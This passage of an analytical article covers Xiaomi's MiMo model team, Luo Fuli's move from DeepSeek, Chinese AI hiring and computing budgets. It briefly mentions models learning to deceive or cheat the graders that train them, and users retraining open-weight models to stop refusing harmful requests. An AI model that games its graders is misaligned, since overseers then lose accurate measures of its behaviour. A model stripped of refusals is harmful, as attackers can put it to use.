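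A short lag does not mean that Chinese companies are about to take the lead. In an interview on 网易 (NetEase), Lee, a Chinese investor and AI entrepreneur, compared the problem to landing on the moon, where the first landing is the hardest and others can follow without knowing the details once somebody has shown that it can be done. At a January 2026 meeting, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned at the same meeting that the gap might be widening.

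Lee also offers some support for Luo's idea of shared progress. He said American companies all studied DeepSeek when its model came out, so each side learned from the other.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open models is that their release is irreversible. If a company finds that a model on its own service helps people do something dangerous, it can block the users, change the model or switch it off. It can't do any of this with a copy on somebody else's computer. Xiaomi no longer offers V2.5-Pro through its paid service, but anyone who downloaded the model can still run it and modify it, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. Xiaomi MiMo's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has shown about 149,000 downloads for MiMo-V2.5 alone, though that count can include repeat downloads by the same user.

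Chinese researchers have raised the problem too. In 2024 Tsinghua AIR, an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, recommended that governments require registration of AI systems above certain capability thresholds, including open-source copies and derived versions. If a system crossed a red line, it and every copy would have to be shut down immediately. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce this for a model with thousands of private copies.

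One possible defence of Luo's position is that open models trail closed ones, so society has had some time to prepare for what an open model can do. This defence weakens as the lag shrinks, and the shrinking lag is part of her own case. A better defence is that openness prevents a dangerous concentration of power. Lee says the closed companies believe that whoever reaches AGI first will have a crushing advantage over every competitor. If they are right, leaving AGI to one company or government could be worse than letting many people have it.

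That argument is strong, but Luo's forecast also means a mistake could do more harm. If AGI arrives by April 2028 and open developers are a few months behind, one of them may have to decide that same year whether to publish the weights of an AGI, and any testing would have to come before that decision.

The MiMo team's V2.6-Pro scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. Xiaomi published the score as a comparison with rival models, but it also roughly measures how much the release could help an attacker. It does not show how often the model refuses to help with an attack, and refusals offer limited protection once users can retrain the model.

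The team's checks against cheating address another risk, that training will teach a model to deceive the people and programs that grade it. If Luo is right that models will soon help train their successors, these checks will matter more, because cheating could pass from one model to the next.

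## Xiaomi's wider recruitment of AI researchers

Luo is the only person publicly known to have moved from DeepSeek to Xiaomi. The press has reported one other senior hire from a leading Chinese AI company, Kong Tao (孔涛), who used to run ByteDance's robotics team. Unlike Luo's move, his has not been confirmed. Nobody from Moonshot AI or Alibaba's Qwen team is publicly known to have joined Xiaomi, though the company has surely hired other researchers whom the press has not named.

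### Kong Tao and the robotics team

TMTPost reported on 9 August 2026 that Kong leads Xiaomi's work on foundation models for robots, the large general-purpose models that control them. It cited the Chinese financial outlet 21财经, whose unnamed sources said that Kong joined in the summer of 2025 and brought a good number of ByteDance employees with him. TechNode's *Former ByteDance robotics head reportedly joins Xiaomi* (2026) appeared a day later and cited another site, IT Home. The details match so closely that both articles probably come from one report. Neither quotes Xiaomi or Kong.

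The story's specific details make it more believable. The sources told 21财经 that Kong held long one-to-one talks with staff to assess the team. They put the robotics division at about 200 people and described it as highly secretive. Kong's team has its own office, employees can't see the names or members of other departments, and Kong does not have to appear on camera when executives meet online. That secrecy would explain why the news took a year to come out. It also makes Luo's reported absence from Xiaomi's staff records in early 2025 even weaker evidence that she had not joined.

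The only available check on the report is inconclusive. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) presents a model, trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Kong is not among the paper's 33 authors. Leaving the head of a team off its main paper would be odd, but 21财经's sources also said that several departments explore the same ideas in parallel, so a different team may have built this model.

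### What author lists can and can't show

DeepSeek puts an asterisk beside contributors who have left, which is how its V3 report confirmed Luo's departure. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) marks eight people, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) marks ten of about 270 in research and engineering. Three people are marked in both reports, for a total of 15 departures.

None of the eight people marked in V3.2 is among the 57 core contributors listed in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, which describes a model released the same month. This is modest evidence that Luo's former colleagues did not follow her to the MiMo team in 2025. The seven people newly marked in V4 had no asterisk in December 2025, so they probably left DeepSeek too late to work on V2-Flash, and their absence from its list means little.

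Looking for names that appear in both companies' lists is riskier. Liang Zhao is a core contributor to V2-Flash and to two earlier Xiaomi models, described in *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MiMo-Audio* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A Liang Zhao also appears in DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 lists, with no asterisk in either. These are two people, unless one researcher was working for both competitors at once. Zhao is a very common surname, and "Liang" written without tones can stand for several Chinese characters. V4's list has Yao Li twice in a row, presumably because DeepSeek employs two people whose names look identical in Latin letters. Both companies also have a Peng Zhang, but DeepSeek's works in business and compliance, while Xiaomi's contributed to a speech model.

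Someone could also move from one company to the other and appear in both sets of papers without producing a match, because the names may be written differently. *MiMo-Audio* lists its corresponding author only as "Cici", and the robotics paper credits an "Optimus Qin", which looks like a nickname. DeepSeek sometimes uses initials, so the "Z.Z. Ren" of V3.2 is probably the "Zhizhou Ren" of V4.

Counting asterisks can also understate departures, because each list covers only the people who worked on that model. Five of the eight people marked in V3.2 do not appear in V4, so a count from the V4 list alone would miss them.

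Luo's case is convincing because the asterisk, her later Xiaomi affiliation and her own announcement all agree. Nobody else has even two of these.

### The 2026 hiring programme

In March 2026 Lei Jun announced an AI hiring programme and said Xiaomi would spend 16 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) that year on AI research, development and capital investment. According to TechNode, the programme covers senior specialists, graduates from universities around the world, and interns. The jobs, based in Beijing, Nanjing and Shenzhen, include training and running large models, making AI work well on devices, and designing AI systems for cars.

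The 16 billion yuan covers equipment as well as staff, and Xiaomi has not said how much goes to salaries or to MiMo. Reinforcement learning for the two MiMo-V2.6 models cost about $3.5 million, less than 0.2% of that sum, but this figure excludes the more expensive earlier stages of training. Xiaomi could afford the 16 billion yuan, since Wang reported that it held 151.6 billion yuan in cash in the autumn of 2024.

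The campus and intern parts of the programme may matter more than the senior hires that make the news. Wenhan Ma, who did the work on Rollout Routing Replay (R3), the fix for unstable training, as an intern, was a core contributor to MiMo-7B before the R3 paper came out and to V2-Flash after it. The paper was a joint project with Peking University, where Luo studied, and shows a working connection that can bring students into the team. The university also published a profile of Luo, *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch* (2026), two months before Lei's announcement, but the profile is publicity and not evidence about recruitment.

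Alibaba's experience suggests that a company can build a strong team mostly this way. For *AI人才3次大迁徙*, 徐 (2026) interviewed headhunters about where Chinese AI researchers have moved since 2022. One of them, Zhang Yao, said Alibaba had built its foundation-model team almost entirely from campus recruits and people it trained itself, and had hired very few experienced outsiders between 2023 and 2025. Alibaba's Qwen became one of the most widely used families of open models during those years.

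### Computing power as an attraction

Wang wrote in December 2024 that Xiaomi reportedly had 6,500 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and planned a large cluster. When Luo confirmed her move eleven months later, KrASIA's *Former DeepSeek researcher joins Xiaomi* (2025) mentioned media reports of a plan for 10,000 GPUs. Xiaomi has not confirmed either number or announced that such a cluster is running.

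Its public training runs allow a rough check of the reported plan. 中国宁波网's *每小时成本超3万美元！沉寂半年后小米罗福莉直播大模型训练过程* (2026), a reprint from the news site The Paper, gives the costs partway through as $890,000 for 43 hours of training V2.6-Pro and $397,000 for 38 hours of V2.6-Flash, or about $31,000 an hour combined. DeepSeek's V3.2 report assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At that price, Xiaomi was using the equivalent of about 15,000 GPUs, though the true number could be half that if the chips were newer and more expensive. The calculation suggests that the MiMo team had access to computing power on about the scale of the plan, but it can't show that Xiaomi built the cluster, because the company may have rented some of the GPUs.

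Researchers care about computing power because they can't finish much of their work without it. An idea that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take thousands of GPUs several days. A researcher who has to wait for GPUs tests fewer ideas. The share of a company's computing power that a researcher controls probably matters most to them, and a smaller company can compete on that. In September Luo wrote that a team of several dozen people had committed all of its computing power to finding out how far reinforcement learning could scale, according to 凤凰网. Few researchers at a company with many rival teams would get to do that.

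Computing power is only part of the attraction. The headhunters who spoke to 徐 attributed the moves mainly to a company's share price, its commitment to large models, and whether its hierarchy suits the work. The share price matters because stock makes up more than half of core technical staff's pay at large technology companies. Xiaomi looked good on this measure when it approached Luo, since its shares had risen 121% in 2024.

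Even very high salaries are small compared with the cost of training. The ten million yuan a year that Xiaomi reportedly offered Luo would have paid for about 45 hours of the two V2.6 runs. A good research leader who prevents one failed run a year could easily save the company more than that salary.

### How DeepSeek has kept its staff

Xiaomi's two known hires are few for the Chinese market. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed model team in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. One was Feng Jiashi, who now heads Tencent's multimodal team. Others started companies, as Justin Lin (Lin Junyang) did after leaving Qwen. The headhunters 徐 cites said that ByteDance used to hire the most model researchers and that Tencent now does.

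DeepSeek has lost fewer people. Allen, a partner at the recruitment firm Bosi Talent, said its core staff had rarely left until one person recently did to start a company. That seems to conflict with the V4 report, which marks Daya Guo, the first-named author of the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, as having left by the spring of 2026. Allen may define "core" very narrowly. Still, the report marks only ten of about 270 people as having left. DeepSeek doesn't state where any of the ten went, so its reports don't document another move to compare with Luo's.

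Money is one reason people stay. The headhunter Zhao Jie told 徐 that the core pre-training staff still at DeepSeek and at Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, mostly have large option grants and high pay. According to ChinaTechNews, specialists there with three to five years of experience now routinely earn ten million yuan or more a year in cash and equity, and an outside offer to a senior DeepSeek researcher must reach at least 20 million to be competitive. These figures come from recruiters, who have an interest in overstating pay. If they are roughly right, the offer that made Luo famous in 2024 would be ordinary for her field two years later.

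Zhao added that such people gain little from moving to a similar job unless, like Luo, they can take charge of an entire area. This is an outsider's view, but it fits what happened. Xiaomi had a young model team and no famous researcher leading it, so it could offer her a job that DeepSeek, whose founder is closely involved in research, probably could not. Only one person could have that job, which may partly explain why no one else is known to have followed her.

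Tao (2026) reported in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that DeepSeek was also hiring, and had opened about 150 positions in September 2026 for engineers with two to ten years of experience. None of these were research jobs, though the company had held a broader recruitment drive in June.

### Did hiring drive MiMo's progress?

The March 2026 programme came too late to explain most of MiMo's progress. Xiaomi had already released V2-Flash and was releasing V2-Pro that month, so new recruits could have made much difference only to later models, especially V2.6. Kong's reported job is in robotics. If recruitment from rivals helped MiMo before March 2026, it was mostly through Luo or people whose names are unknown.

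Many of the people who built V2-Flash were already at Xiaomi, which set up its large-model team in April 2023. Of the 21 core contributors to MiMo-7B, 16 are also core contributors to V2-Flash. The list that Yue and colleagues published in June 2025 already includes 31 of V2-Flash's 57 core contributors. A few of these matches could be coincidences, but 31 matches within one team could not all be.

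The other 26, including Luo, are new names, so the core of the team grew a great deal in about half a year. Some probably came straight from university, some from other parts of Xiaomi and some from competitors, but the list doesn't show who came from where.

MiMo also relied on published methods. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning it builds on, came from DeepSeek, and a key part of V2-Flash's attention design came from OpenAI. Two laboratories can also adopt the same idea at about the same time. DeepSeek trained V4 by merging separate specialist models through on-policy distillation, much as Xiaomi had done for V2-Flash a few months earlier, and DeepSeek credited the technique to work by others.

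R3 is the most interesting case because Luo might have brought something with her from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3.2 report describes a technique called Keep Routing, which is essentially R3. Xiaomi published the idea first, but DeepSeek says it had used the technique since V3-0324, a model released in March 2025, after Luo had left. She could have known of early work on the problem. But the fix is fairly obvious once someone notices the mismatch, and a related form of routing replay already existed, so independent discovery seems at least as likely.

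Computing power probably explains MiMo's progress better than secrets brought in from outside. DeepSeek's V3.2 report listed too little computation in the later stages of training as one of three main weaknesses of open models. Xiaomi then spent heavily on that part of training, and V2.6-Pro improved a good deal during it. But extra GPUs were not enough, because the team also had to decide what to train, prepare tasks, keep the run stable and stop the model from cheating.

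Luo's arrival, the growth of the team and the increase in computing power came so close together that nobody outside Xiaomi can separate their effects. Most likely, Xiaomi already had capable researchers and enough money, and Luo's main contribution was deciding how to use them. Recruiting her probably mattered a good deal, but there is little sign that MiMo's progress depended on hiring many people from rival laboratories.
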